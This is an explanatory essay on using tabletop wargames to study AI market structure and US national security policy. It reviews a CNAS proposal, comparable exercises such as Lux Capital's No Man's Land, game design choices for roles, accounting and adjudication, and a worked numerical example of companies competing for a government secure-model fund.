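# Tabletop wargames for studying AI markets and national security

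## The proposal, and the AI market it is meant to study

In a tabletop wargame, people in assigned roles make decisions in turns, and the consequences of each turn shape the next. Armed forces have used such games for decades to think through battles and crises. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a May 2026 discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Gertz and Kilcrease proposed using them to study the market for artificial intelligence. Players would represent AI companies and public officials and react to hypothetical market scenarios. Gertz and Kilcrease hope the games will expose the tensions and unexpected effects of market shaping. Market shaping is government action that aims to change what companies find profitable, such as a purchase, a subsidy, an export rule or a liability law.

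The proposal is a single sentence in the paper's conclusion, after some thirty pages on how AI companies earn money and what governments could do about it. It leaves almost every design question open, including how many rounds to play, who works out the results of a move, and how prices and profits enter the game. CNAS has run its own wargame on trade between states, but Gertz and Kilcrease did not sketch an AI version. Their account of the market does supply most of what a designer would have to include in one.

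Gertz and Kilcrease start from a gap in their own field. Specialists in AI and national security follow technical progress closely, especially when AI might reach particular capabilities. When they discuss commerce, they usually worry only that competition to release models tempts companies to skimp on safety. Gertz and Kilcrease accept that concern but think security also depends on who pays for AI, how much those customers care about safety, and how many sellers they can choose from. Economists study these questions, but they and the security specialists seldom talk to each other.

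The paper draws on dozens of confidential interviews in the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington and the United Arab Emirates, with chip companies, data-centre builders, AI developers, investors, customers and officials. Confidentiality probably made people franker, but it also keeps readers from checking who holds which view. Gertz and Kilcrease assume that leading US systems will reach "powerful AI", meaning broad reasoning and autonomous action, within three to five years. They do not claim that any one market structure is safer than another. They argue for a game because officials will be too late if they wait until a market has shifted to start working out a response.

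### How a wargame differs from its neighbours

Several other methods also explore futures for AI, and people often lump them together with wargames.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is a story of about 6,000 words that opens in early 2027 with three dominant companies competing for markets and investment. A written scenario like this can be careful and well informed, but the writer chooses everybody's moves, so no company can do anything the writer did not think of.

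In a computer simulation, software plays every part. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation of the industry that tests and ranks AI models, and lists policy questions it could be used to study. One is whether a ranking site that charges for submissions steers money toward aggressive submitters at consumers' expense. Another is whether disclosure laws reduce the gaming of tests, though this study is so far only planned in the design. Researchers can run a simulation many times under different rules, but its participants have only the options that the programmers gave them.

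A game-theory model simplifies the situation further, to a few choices with fixed payoffs. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race between two companies that each choose Safe or Unsafe in every round, without seeing the other's choice. A safe company earns 1.0 in a round if its rival is safe and 0.6 if the rival is unsafe. An unsafe company earns 2.4 or 2.0 in those same two cases, so choosing Unsafe always earns 1.4 more per round. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round has a 0.2 chance of being the last, which makes the average length nine rounds. The company that has made more progress by the end wins a prize of 100. However, a random draw, with odds that depend on unsafe choices, can wipe out everything a company has earned.

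People can play such a model as well as solve it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of anonymous strangers played rival companies and chose safe or unsafe development in each round. The experiment is close to a wargame because it has human players, turns and consequences, but its players have only two options. A wargame player in charge of an AI company might offer to buy the rival, threaten to build the next data centre abroad, ask a senator for help or turn down a government contract. Somebody then has to decide what the move leads to, using fixed rules, a computer model or an expert's judgement, which designers call adjudication.

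For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney had six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy investigate, discuss and then estimate how likely it was that the US government would lead a project to build advanced AI. A wargame can't produce a trustworthy estimate of this kind, because each session follows only one of many possible paths. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, states that games cannot predict the future. They can show trade-offs, let observers study how people reach decisions, and bring some attention to unlikely events with grave consequences. CSIS estimates that a typical analytical game for the US government costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars.

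### Who sells AI, and who buys it

Gertz and Kilcrease divide the industry into three layers, which together make up the AI stack. The bottom layer is infrastructure, which consists of chips, data centres and the cloud services that rent out computing power. The middle layer is foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that developers train on broad data. The top layer is applications, the products that people use.

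Most of the money made from AI so far has gone to companies at the bottom of the supply chain. Nvidia, which designs the majority of advanced AI chips, took in $130 billion in its 2025 financial year and kept 56 percent of it as net profit, about five times the average rate for large US companies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips. Three American companies (Google, Amazon and Microsoft) hold about two-thirds of the world's cloud market.

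Business is much less secure in the model layer, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead. A new model earns well for only a few months before a rival releases a better one and another developer gives away a comparable one. The free models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters. By one estimate that Gertz and Kilcrease cite, open-weight models hold about 30 percent of the market and cost users roughly 90 percent less. When the paper came out, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Their investor documents projected profits from 2028 for Anthropic and from 2030 for OpenAI.

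The layers are also linked by ownership and investment. Google makes its own chips, runs its own data centres, trains its own models and sells applications. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI under terms that commit OpenAI to buying Nvidia chips. Circular deals like this can make demand look larger than it is, and they give a chip company a stake in which model company wins. A game that treated each company as a separate player with its own budget would leave out these links.

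What companies build depends on whom they hope to sell to, and the paper distinguishes four end markets. Enterprises, meaning businesses that buy AI for their own work, tend to be cautious because they must satisfy regulators and their security departments can block purchases. They should therefore reward developers whose models behave reliably. Gertz and Kilcrease consider it good news that industry insiders expect this to become the largest market. But they say businesses struggle to tell safe products from unsafe ones, since developers write their technical disclosures for other developers. They add that caution slows sales. Census Bureau surveys in March 2026 found that only 18 percent of US businesses were using AI for anything, and only slightly more expected to be using it within six months.

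Consumers are a weaker source of pressure for safety. A person may care about the theft of their own data but hardly at all about whether the same product makes cyberattacks easier in general, and companies that earn their money from advertising or small subscriptions have reason to maximise use. Governments are the most risk-averse buyers, especially for military purposes, but they are also the only customers with armies and police forces, and they may press a developer to loosen its safeguards. The last market is internal use, where a company keeps a model to itself to write its next model's code or to trade stocks. Fewer people can then misuse the model, but outsiders also see less of it. Gertz and Kilcrease give the hypothetical case of a biotech company whose secret automated research accidentally creates a dangerous pathogen.

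The proposal considers the AI market alongside three US national security interests. The first is enabling beneficial uses of AI while limiting misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The second is having reliable and controllable systems, which do what their developers and users intend. The third is geopolitical advantage, above all over China, in developing AI and spreading it abroad. These interests conflict. If the government pushes companies to stay ahead of China, they may test their systems less, but the country may lose its lead if the government halts development until the systems are safe.

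### Why concentration cuts both ways

Market concentration is the degree to which a few companies hold most of a market. Gertz and Kilcrease argue that more concentration is not simply good or bad for security, and they work through the possibilities in turn.

If one company pulls far ahead of the rest, perhaps because its AI becomes good enough to improve itself, it could keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and hostile states. With no rival close behind, it could also give safety research time to keep up. Anthropic gave a small demonstration of restricting access in April 2026, when it withheld its Mythos model from public release and offered it to approved users for strengthening cyber defences. But society would come to depend on the dominant company so heavily that no government could let it fail, or easily make it do anything it disliked, and a flaw in its one product would affect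 users everywhere.

In the opposite case, many small sellers offer cheap, interchangeable models. No seller dominates, and both the benefits and the dangers spread widely. Export controls stop working once buyers can find a substitute elsewhere. Reports that the paper cites also put safeguards at 5 to 16 percent of the computing cost of running a leading model, so a company whose competitors skip them has a reason to skip them too.

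Gertz and Kilcrease think the most likely outcome lies in between, with a handful of companies behind high barriers to entry. Customers could then leave a supplier that abused its position, and officials could negotiate with all the major companies together. But these companies might also race each other and cut corners, or they might agree on common safety practices, which can look a lot like collusion to a competition lawyer.

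These arguments rest on hypothetical cases. The paper offers no data linking concentration to security outcomes, and an industry this young could hardly supply much. A wargame looks most sensible for studying concentration when there are three or four sellers, because the outcome then depends on what a few executives and officials expect of one another. A model might capture a market with one seller or a thousand, since the market's structure largely determines the outcome.

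### The levers, and what governments have done with them

Export controls restrict who may buy advanced American AI chips, and China is their main target. The policy was unsettled when Gertz and Kilcrease wrote. The Trump administration had relaxed the controls on certain chips for China but had not yet approved sales in significant numbers. It had also announced that it would not enforce the worldwide controls that the Biden administration issued in its last days, but had not made clear what, if anything, would replace them. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that strict controls may lead third countries to build on Chinese equipment instead, as many did with Huawei's 5G networks. The United States would then lose both the sales and the chance to attach conditions to them.

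Export promotion is the other half of the policy. The Commerce Department has an AI Exports programme. The administration has also signed agreements for very large data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, though progress on these was slow as of April 2026. The paper proposes making access to American infrastructure conditional on data-centre security and checks on customers' identities.

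Gertz and Kilcrease want governments to demand safe products when they buy AI, expecting private buyers to copy the requirements. The Pentagon used its buying power differently in early 2026, after Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for failing to reach a similar one, as Fortune (2026) reported. A game that let the government player use contracts only to raise safety standards could not have produced this episode.

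Disclosure rules try to give customers and investors information they can act on. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027 with a 72-hour limit (The Paypers, "New York RAISE Act", November 2026). Gertz and Kilcrease would go further and have companies report severe risks to the federal government even when a model is for internal use only.

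Unclear liability makes AI products harder to insure. When one does harm, the blame might fall on the model's developer, the company that built an application on it or the customer who deployed it, and US law gives little guidance on how to divide it. Courts are already hearing cases about people who killed themselves or others after long exchanges with chatbots. Insurers dislike this uncertainty, and some large ones have begun to exclude AI from their general liability policies. A few start-ups sell AI cover. If legislators settled who pays, insurers could set premiums and charge careful companies less. Until then, cautious businesses may not buy AI products.

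Antitrust guidance would set out how much concentration the government will accept and which kinds of cooperation between companies are safe from prosecution. The closest real step is an April 2026 memorandum in which the White House promised, without giving details at the time, to help American companies coordinate against distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on a competitor's outputs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say that Chinese companies have distilled their models.

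The paper recommends assessing the risks of Chinese models used in the United States, then restricting them where the assessments justify it. Many American start-ups and at least one large firm, Airbnb, already use these models. Any restriction would therefore affect American customers as well as Chinese suppliers, so Gertz and Kilcrease pair it with support for American open-weight models.

The last lever is government ownership. The US government holds 10 percent of Intel, and the paper urges it to use the stake to speed the company's revival as a domestic chipmaker. The paper gives little attention to the problems that the government's own investment could cause.

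### Has anyone played it?

A short search of news reports and research papers from May to early December 2026 found no game of the kind Gertz and Kilcrease describe, though a company or agency could have run one privately. Several exercises are similar, but each lacks an essential part.

The most instructive exercises took place in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and the officials lost any leverage they had from dealing with a single developer. They also faced a small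 version of the ownership problem, because the state had funded FlowGPT's maker, and acting against the company meant admitting a failure and accepting the political and economic consequences. But nobody played the company, so the officials never faced a chief executive who might bargain, stall or threaten to leave.

Other exercises in 2026 had different subjects. In July, members of the US House of Representatives weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks during a Taiwan crisis (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). A week before the CNAS paper appeared, the Army hosted 14 senior cybersecurity executives from technology companies at the Pentagon for an exercise on cyber defence (U.S. Army, 2026, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*). *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for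 public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere have been privately working through the political revolt they expect after an AI catastrophe, without government officials taking part.

*No Man's Land*, an older game from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, has the cast closest to the one proposed. Its eight players run American AI companies, politics and defence. Payload, a space-industry news outlet, reported that at a session hosted by the Aerospace Corporation, five government participants played the chief executives and three people from the private sector played the Pentagon, Congress and the White House. Danny Crichton, who led the session, wanted each side to feel the other's frustrations. The swap suits that purpose, but it makes the session weak evidence of how AI companies would respond to a new policy, because government participants made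 the companies' decisions.

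## How to build a market into a wargame

Wargame designers start from a problem that a sponsor wants to solve. The *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a guide for novices from NATO Allied Command Transformation, advises teams to stop designing if the sponsor cannot name one. For example, government agencies might need a secure AI model, but officials don't know whether a purchase fund would persuade companies to build it. "Explore the AI market" would be too vague. The handbook also advises limiting each game to three or four objectives. Officials who also want to cover chip exports and chatbot liability should probably commission a separate game for each topic.

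The sponsor can also distort the question. In *Gaming the Political Economy of Conflict*, Enbaye, Hensing and Rotmann (2024) describe a game they built about armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo and the money that sustains them. They warn that when a ministry pays for such a game, designers may arrange it around the ministry's own options and neglect everything else that matters in the conflict. An AI game designed this way would open every turn with a government policy to which the companies react. Designers can easily correct this by letting the companies move first in some turns.

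### Roles, goals and private information

A game about the secure-model question needs several rival AI companies and a government buyer. RAND, an American research institute, runs exercises called Day After AGI in which participants act as a committee of the National Security Council and recommend a government response to a crisis. Those roles suit a question about how officials deliberate, but a market game also needs players who can turn the officials down.

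The designer then has to choose which parts of the market to give to people and which to leave to rules. Investors and customers both limit what a company can agree to. Curtiss's *The Power of Games* describes an investor whose "no-war" policy barred a company from using its drone technology for warfare. The company formed a new entity, which licensed the technology for strikes, while the original company kept to deliveries and reconnaissance. If a designer had made the investor's policy a flat ban in the rules, players could not have found this workaround. A person playing the investor could have objected to it, bargained over it or ignored it.

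Each added player slows the game, and Enbaye and colleagues caution that some teams may end up as bystanders. Ordinary business customers are numerous and fairly predictable, so a rule can usually represent them, but a large investor should probably have its own player.

Software might fill seats that are hard to fill with people, such as a Chinese developer's. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game in which NATO defence attachés faced a hypothetical Arctic crisis, with an AI system acting as a state. The organisers wanted to learn whether the system could imitate a state credibly. Software would need a similar trial before it played a rival company.

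Each player also needs a private goal more specific than maximising profit. The head of an AI company might need steady revenue before a share sale, or might care far more about having the most capable model than about profit. The role sheets in *No Man's Land* give its five chief executives different motives of this kind. Officials also need different goals. A procurement office wants the model delivered, while a competition authority wants several companies to still be able to build the next one.

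The more detail a designer puts into these goals, the more the designer's assumptions influence the result. In the Congo game, Enbaye and colleagues set only broad objectives and let the players, many of whom knew the subject well, decide what counted as success. Real executives could handle the same freedom, but students would need more guidance.

Finally, the designer has to decide what the players know about one another. In the Congo game, everyone could see everyone else's finances, which made the game easier to run but ruled out bluffing about money. Openness does more harm in a market game, because much of the bargaining between a company and a government depends on facts that only the company has. Each company should therefore get a private sheet with its cash, its costs and the progress of its next model. It can then tell the government that a secure version would cost twice as much,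 and the official has to decide whether to believe it.

### Money and prices

Unlike a military game, a market game has to keep accounts. At a minimum, every company needs a budget that carries over between turns, so that a failed product leaves it with less to spend. Enbaye and colleagues tracked each armed group's income, running costs and balance in a spreadsheet that moderators updated from the players' moves. The same layout would work for an AI company, with sales in place of roadblock income and computing power as the largest cost.

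The game should let companies charge different buyers different prices for computing power. Gertz and Kilcrease point out that a company with a dominant cloud business could supply computing power to its own model developers far more cheaply than to competing ones. If the designer prints a single price, no player can use that tactic and no official can learn to look for it. The accounts should also show where money came from, so that players don't mistake circular deals for customer demand.

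Players chase whatever the designer counts. The Congo game's map showed the income available in each area, and Enbaye and colleagues concluded that it drew attention away from their guidance on social factors. They also warn of false precision. A company balance of 41.7 looks like a measurement even when the designer made up every figure behind it. If an AI game keeps a running total of cash but not of security failures, players will probably run their companies recklessly, and the organisers could easily mistake this for a finding.

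### Moves and the length of a turn

Players will spend most turns on ordinary business such as setting prices, releasing a model, bidding for a contract or lobbying. NATO recommends turn sheets that limit how many moves a player can enter, because players reveal their priorities when they can't do everything. Two moves and one public statement per turn would be a reasonable start.

A market game also needs moves that change who is in the market or which government can regulate them. To merge, two companies need each other's consent, their investors' consent and clearance from the competition authority, which may take several turns. A company that moves abroad must find a host country with enough electricity and chips, and it may lose its American government customers. A company can also refuse a contract or its terms. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows why the game needs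 this option and why the government player needs ways to retaliate. CNAS's *The Pentagon and Silicon Valley* (2026) presents the dispute as a question of how the government can get the AI it needs without damaging the industry that makes it. Players can't explore that question if the rules make companies accept every contract.

Each turn represents a period of time in the story and takes a certain amount of time to play. Kilcrease and Gertz's *Game Over?* describes a full-day CNAS game about tariffs with three turns, set in April 2025, October 2025 and October 2026. That schedule suits AI markets poorly, because a new model can lose its lead within months, while a data centre takes years to build. Turns that each represent three months would be a workable compromise, with large projects that produce results only after several turns.

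The number of turns also depends on how much time the players can spare. The Army's exercise with senior technology executives in April 2026 lasted half a day, and the U.S. Army lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies. A four-hour session with a 30-minute briefing and a 45-minute debrief has room for three 55-minute turns, including the time it takes to work out the results. That is barely enough for players to face the consequences of their early decisions. Organisers who want six turns will probably have to recruit less senior players.

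### Three ways to decide what happens

The results of a move can come from fixed payoff rules, an economic model or an expert referee. In *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, Turnitsa (2016) orders these methods from rigid to free, by how much freedom they leave the referee. He also describes a method in which the players argue over whether a move should succeed, then the referee sets a probability and rolls dice. This method works less well for a market, since a player acting as a chief executive would be arguing about the sales of her own product.

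With fixed payoff rules, the designer writes down the consequences of each move before play. For example, a company might gain five points of market share if it cuts its price by a fifth. Turns go quickly, and organisers can compare one session with another. But the designer has to assume that the list of moves is complete and that each payoff is about right. Players hunt for loopholes, and when one of them proposes something sensible that the rules don't cover, the referee has to refuse it or improvise.

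With an economic model, a computer uses equations to calculate demand, prices and profits from all the players' moves together. It can track side effects that no referee would calculate by hand, such as a price cut that helps a rival's cloud business. The designer doesn't have to guess each outcome but must assume the relationships behind them, above all how strongly buyers respond to price and quality. The players' moves must also fit the model's inputs.

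Military organisations disagree about how far to rely on models. CICDE's *Wargaming Handbook*, from the French armed forces' doctrine centre, pairs analytical games with rigid rules, algorithms and the most realistic data possible. NATO Allied Command Transformation warns that simulations take a lot of work to set up and can distract from the players' decisions. NATO's caution seems right for AI markets, because the data are poor. Armies have studied battles for centuries, yet Turnitsa notes that the factors in the best-known equations for battle losses are extremely hard to get right and change with the situation. An estimate of how customers responded to chatbot prices in 2024 may be useless for the AI agents of 2026.

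An expert umpire can rule on anything the players invent. In the tariff game, Kilcrease and Gertz used a board with spaces for economic, security and political indicators. After each turn, the adjudicators used rules of thumb to place red, yellow or green markers on it. Markers piled up fastest on the trade indicator for countries that depended heavily on trade or on the American market. The adjudicators also asked the players what they had intended their moves to achieve. Kilcrease and Gertz used the board mainly to start a conversation about consequences, not to forecast inflation or anything else precisely.

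The weakness of having an umpire decide market outcomes is that the umpire's beliefs determine how the market behaves. An umpire who thinks competition makes companies careless will rule that way, and the players will adapt. Readers of the final report may then mistake the umpire's opinion for evidence of how companies behave. Fixed rules and models also reflect opinions, but anyone can inspect them before the game.

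Combining formulas with human judgment makes the most sense. Enbaye and colleagues used a calculator for fights between armed groups and left most other decisions to two adjudicators, with an academic expert on hand. A game about AI markets could use a formula for routine sales and an umpire for mergers, threats and surprises.

### Cards and dice for technical risk

Nobody knows in advance whether a new model will work, so a game about building one needs an element of chance. Turnitsa gives the example of a naval gun that fires 100 rounds, each with a one-in-four chance of hitting. A deterministic rule always gives 25 hits, whereas under a random rule the number varies and the player has to plan for bad luck.

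*TradeSpace* (Lin, Millette, Walsh and Chauvin, 2025), a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition symposium, shows how to build a market into a game about technology that a government is buying. The US Space Force's Space Systems Command developed the game with the consultancy Toffler Associates to train the managers of its purchasing programmes. Three to six players run one programme for six to twelve hours. They watch the three traditional variables of cost, schedule and performance, and four that the game adds: favourability, the health of the supplier industry, fit with the wider mission, and complexity, which measures how hard the design is to build. An ambitious design raises complexity, which makes suppliers more likely to fail to deliver.

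Each round brings challenge cards with new problems or opportunities. Responding to a card uses up Attention, which represents the team's time and energy, and the team never has enough for everything. The players tell the facilitator what they want to do. Sometimes the facilitator treats their plan as a trade-off, such as a higher cost for a faster schedule. If the outcome is uncertain, the players roll a twelve-sided die and add points for earlier investments in their own office.

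This would carry over easily to an AI game. Suppose a secure model passes inspection on a roll of 8 or more. An unprepared company succeeds five times in twelve, or 42 percent of the time, and each point it buys through extra testing adds about 8 percentage points. Choosing the threshold is hard because nobody can reliably estimate the odds of success for a safety technique still in development. A designer can at least repeat a turn with different thresholds and see whether the companies' choices change.

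Two groups tried the Space Force game in November 2024, using the same scenario. Both delivered quickly, but with large cost overruns and slightly weak performance. Players liked the game and most said they had learned from it. That is encouraging for a training tool, but it is not evidence that the game's odds resemble those of real programmes.

The trial also exposed two design faults. First, some players drew cards for retiring experts and for a strike or mass layoffs in the same turn, which wrecked their schedule and made the story hard to believe. Lin and colleagues suggest making catastrophe cards rarer. Second, the programme manager, contracting officer and chief engineer cooperated completely, which would ruin a game about rival companies. In real offices each has their own objectives, and a later version may give them conflicting goals.

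### Injects, scoring and the debrief

Injects are new information or events that the organisers introduce during play, either from a script or from a shuffled deck. A script is better for research because every group then meets the same event at the same time. Gertz and Kilcrease urge officials to think ahead about developments that would weaken American control of computing power, and two of their examples would make good injects. In one, a chip company outside the reach of US export controls comes to rival Nvidia. In the other, better algorithms make it possible to train very capable models with much less computing power. Either would test whether a policy that worked in the first turn still works in the third.

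If the richest company at the end wins, players will behave unrealistically in the last turn, because a ruined reputation can no longer hurt them. Organisers can keep the number of turns secret or give points for loyal customers and unfinished projects. They should also score the policy separately from the players, since all the companies may reach their private goals while the government fails to get its secure model, which would be one of the more interesting results.

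In the debrief, players step out of their roles and explain their choices. NATO suggests asking whether they achieved their goals, and why or why not. In a market game, it is just as important to ask which moves they considered and rejected, because a threat that a company never had to carry out won't appear in the accounts. Curtiss reports that players from start-ups often forget the political effects of their actions, while policymakers often ignore supply and demand. The debrief is the best chance to find out which of these mistakes players would also make at work and which came from the game's rules.

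The team should first play the whole game with substitute players, ideally twice. It would help to invite an economist and offer a prize for finding flaws in the game's accounting.

### A worked example

A political economist interviewed in Lux Capital's *The Global Future of Wargaming in Lithuania* thought of turning the mathematical models from his course into seminar games, because students could follow a solution without really absorbing it. The following example does the same for the secure-model question. The example and all its numbers are invented.

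Three AI companies each have 10 units of effort per turn. A unit of commercial work returns 1.5. The government wants a secure model for its agencies and offers a fund of 12, which the companies share in proportion to the effort they put into that model. Officials think the model needs at least 5 units of effort in total.

If a company puts x units into secure effort and its rivals together put in y, it earns 1.5 × (10 − x) from commercial work and 12x/(x + y) from the fund. A small increase in secure effort loses the company 1.5 per unit in sales and brings in 12y/(x + y)² per unit from the fund, so it should add effort until the two are equal. With three identical companies, y is 2x, so 24x/(9x²) = 1.5. Each company puts in 1.78 units and earns 16.33. This is an equilibrium because no company can do better by changing only its own choice. With n identical companies, a fund of V and a commercial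 return of c per unit, each company puts in V(n − 1)/(n²c) units.

| Situation | Effort per company | Total effort | Target of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 1.78 | 5.33 | Met |
| Two of the three companies merge | 2.00 | 4.00 | Missed |
| Commercial return doubles to 3 | 0.89 | 2.67 | Missed |
| Fund doubles to 24 | 3.56 | 10.67 | Met |

The merger reduces the total because the two partners stop competing with each other for the fund. To get back to 5 units, the government would have to raise the fund from 12 to 15. If the merged company keeps both partners' effort, 20 units in all, it earns 33, barely more than the 32.67 the partners made in total as separate companies. The company that stayed out gains much more, from 16.33 to 18, so it has a good reason to lobby for its rivals' merger, which an official might not expect.

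A commercial boom harms the policy even more, although nobody involved opposes it. If ordinary customers pay twice as much, the fund would need 22.5 to secure the same 5 units, so a government that fixes its budget a year ahead could easily miss its target.

### What players can add to the formula

A spreadsheet can give these answers in a second, without a game. A laboratory market, which pays people according to their results, is the right way to test whether they would settle on 1.78 units. A wargame becomes useful when players do something the formula leaves out.

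The companies might agree to put in only 0.1 units each. They would still split the fund equally, and each would earn 18.85 instead of 16.33, while the government would pay 12 and receive only 0.3 units. The agreement is fragile because a company that secretly raises its effort to 1.06 would earn 23.5 that turn. But if the others then return to normal competition, the cheat would lose slightly more over the next two turns than it gained. The agreement may therefore hold if the players expect a long game and trust each other, though the formula does not account for trust.

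A competent official wouldn't keep paying for 0.3 units. She might replace the shared fund with a fixed price of 1.6 per unit, just above the commercial return, and buy 7.5 units with the same money. The private sheets matter because this works only if she knows the commercial return, and the companies have a strong incentive to tell her it is 2.5. At that price she can afford only 4.8 units and misses the target.

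A foreign investor could disrupt the plan with a small payment. A company that abandons the secure model earns 15 from commercial work, only 1.33 less than before, so an offer slightly above 1.33 could keep it out. The total would then fall to 4, if the other two companies adjust as the formula predicts. The government could outbid the investor, ban the investment or decide that two companies are enough. The player who runs the company might also refuse on principle, or use the offer to get better terms from Washington.

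A company may also release its model openly. Suppose the umpire rules that competition from the free model cuts the commercial return from 1.5 to 1. Total secure effort then rises to 8, because the companies have less to gain from commercial work. The officials at the table would have to argue about whether they had won. The government has done well by the formula's measure, but anyone can now download a capable model, including the states and criminals the secure model was supposed to guard against.

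Players who know the industry might reject the example's premise that effort goes to either commercial or government work. CNAS (2026) reports that Google released its Gemini 3.5 Flash model to consumers and to the Department of War on the same day in May 2026. If half the value of each unit of secure work carried over to commercial products, the lost sales would fall to 0.75 per unit and total effort would double to 10.67. The government would gain as much from that overlap as from doubling its fund.

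### What to record

NATO Allied Command Transformation states that wargames are not reproducible, because they depend on human decisions. A second team can still repeat the set-up and learn whether its players choose differently. It needs the version of the rules that the first team used, the public briefing and private sheets, the starting accounts, the order of the cards, the dice rolls and the time of every inject. It also needs to know who played each role and their professional backgrounds, because a retired general and a former start-up founder may run the same company very differently.

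The organisers should collect each turn sheet before anyone adjudicates it. The umpire should record every ruling, the reason for it and any number it changed, such as the cut in the commercial return after an open release. Side deals are easy to miss because players make them in corridors and over coffee. NATO advises having one or two analysts for each team of players and a plan, written in advance, that links each objective to a question and a way to answer it. For the secure model, the objective might be to learn when companies abandon the fund. The turn sheets would show when they left, and a survey straight after the turn would collect their reasons while they still remember them. Software may take over some of this work. AidData's *Simulating U.S. grand strategy to train current and future policy leaders* describes Plenum, an online platform under development for analysing leaders'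 decisions during play.

Good records also let the organisers test how much the results depend on the adjudication, without recruiting new players. They can give the first turn's sheets to another umpire, or run them through a different model, and compare the results. If the secure model succeeds under one umpire and fails under another on the same moves, the outcome came from the adjudication more than from the companies. The comparison is reliable only for the first turn, because the players' later moves respond to the original umpire's rulings.

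## Games about AI companies and governments

Several groups already run games in which AI companies and governments deal with one another. The games differ most in how much freedom the companies have. In Lux Capital's *No Man's Land*, five players run rival companies and decide whose money to take. In most of RAND's exercises, nobody plays a company and the officials receive the companies' demands as part of the script, so these exercises can't show how companies would respond to a policy.

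### Private and public money in *No Man's Land*

Lux Capital set its game in a near future where a television comedian named Chuck Branner has won the US presidency by promising to replace every federal employee with AI. He has four years to do it, and voters also expect him to revive the economy and protect the country. This comic premise gives the government a pressing reason to buy AI and a deadline for getting it.

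The five companies target different customers. Awesome.Ai makes a product that went viral among teenagers. BoldPrecision sells software to businesses and has excellent sales contacts, though some analysts think it entered the market too early. Caliber has brilliant engineers, many from its founder's old university network, but has yet to work out how to make a profit. DarkLark exists to serve defence agencies, but AI is expensive to develop and private customers have more money. EagerSource develops open-source software, and its founder objects to commercial software on principle.

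The three players on the government side don't share a goal either. The budget director believes in the president's pledge, the congressional liaison wants to win power back from the White House, and the defence official has to weigh the president's popularity against threats to the country.

These roles cover consumers, businesses and governments, three of the four end markets that Gertz and Kilcrease describe. No chip designer, cloud company or investor has its own seat, so the bottom layer of the AI stack is only background. Nobody plays China, although the American side is racing against it.

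The game has four rounds, each representing the yearly passage of the National Defense Authorization Act, the law in which Congress sets defence policy and authorises Pentagon spending. In every round, the companies choose which technologies to develop and which investors to accept, while the government players work out policy and budgets. The American side tries to reach a series of AI milestones before China does. With limited time and information, a chief executive has to compare what private customers might pay with what the government has set aside.

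Lux Capital held the first formal session in February 2024. The idea came from a conversation with Beth Kroman, an adviser to Mike Bloomberg, then chair of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. The guests were senior officers, elected representatives, technology executives and policymakers, and a professional comedian played the president. Lux Capital describes the guests and the staging but not the players' decisions, so the public evidence about how people play comes from a later session.

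That session took place in July 2025 at the Space Transformation Summit, which the Aerospace Corporation hosted with the US Space Force and others. Officials from the Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, joined founders and investors, and the two groups swapped roles.

Sam Ramji, who heads an AI start-up and played on the government side, told Payload that his team lost out in one round because the government had put too little money into AI models for biology and too much into cybersecurity. Biological models turned out to have hardly any commercial market, so nobody else would pay for them. Companies would have built much of the cybersecurity anyway because the market for it is huge.

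A government buyer therefore needs to know how much a payment changes what companies do, as well as how important the technology is. Suppose companies would spend 20 on cybersecurity without any help. A grant of 5 may just replace 5 of their own money, while the same grant might pay for the only biological model that anyone builds. Economists could have explained this in a lecture, but in the game, people who know business well still overlooked it when they had a budget to pass and little time.

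A second pattern involved foreign money. The chief executives could raise capital worldwide, but taking it from some sources, especially China, could lead the government players to cut off funding later. Debra Emmons, the Aerospace Corporation's chief technology officer, said that companies that raised a lot abroad before the government cracked down seemed to get ahead of those that kept to safer investors. Gertz and Kilcrease hope to find this kind of unexpected effect through games. If a restriction exempts earlier deals, companies benefit from raising money before it takes effect, and a government that hints at the restriction for a year gives them time to do so.

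The role swap makes it less clear that real executives would behave this way. But people from the Space Force and a spy agency have more reason than most to be wary of foreign investors, so if even they took the money, the game's rewards for early capital must have been strong. Whether the real rewards are as strong depends on how fast money turns into technical progress, which Lux Capital modelled from conversations with its own staff and with start-up founders. Organisers could learn more by playing the game twice, once with a restriction that takes effect immediately and once with one that the government announces a round ahead.

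Players also found that a company could get ahead by giving its technology away, because a free product undermines rivals who have to sell theirs. Gertz and Kilcrease propose supporting American open-weight models, but that support would help some American companies damage others, which might include suppliers the Pentagon needs.

All of this is based on what a few participants remembered afterwards. Curtiss reports seeing almost no games about technology adoption at wargaming conferences, which may be why there is no obvious similar game to check *No Man's Land* against.

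### How *Intelligence Rising* works

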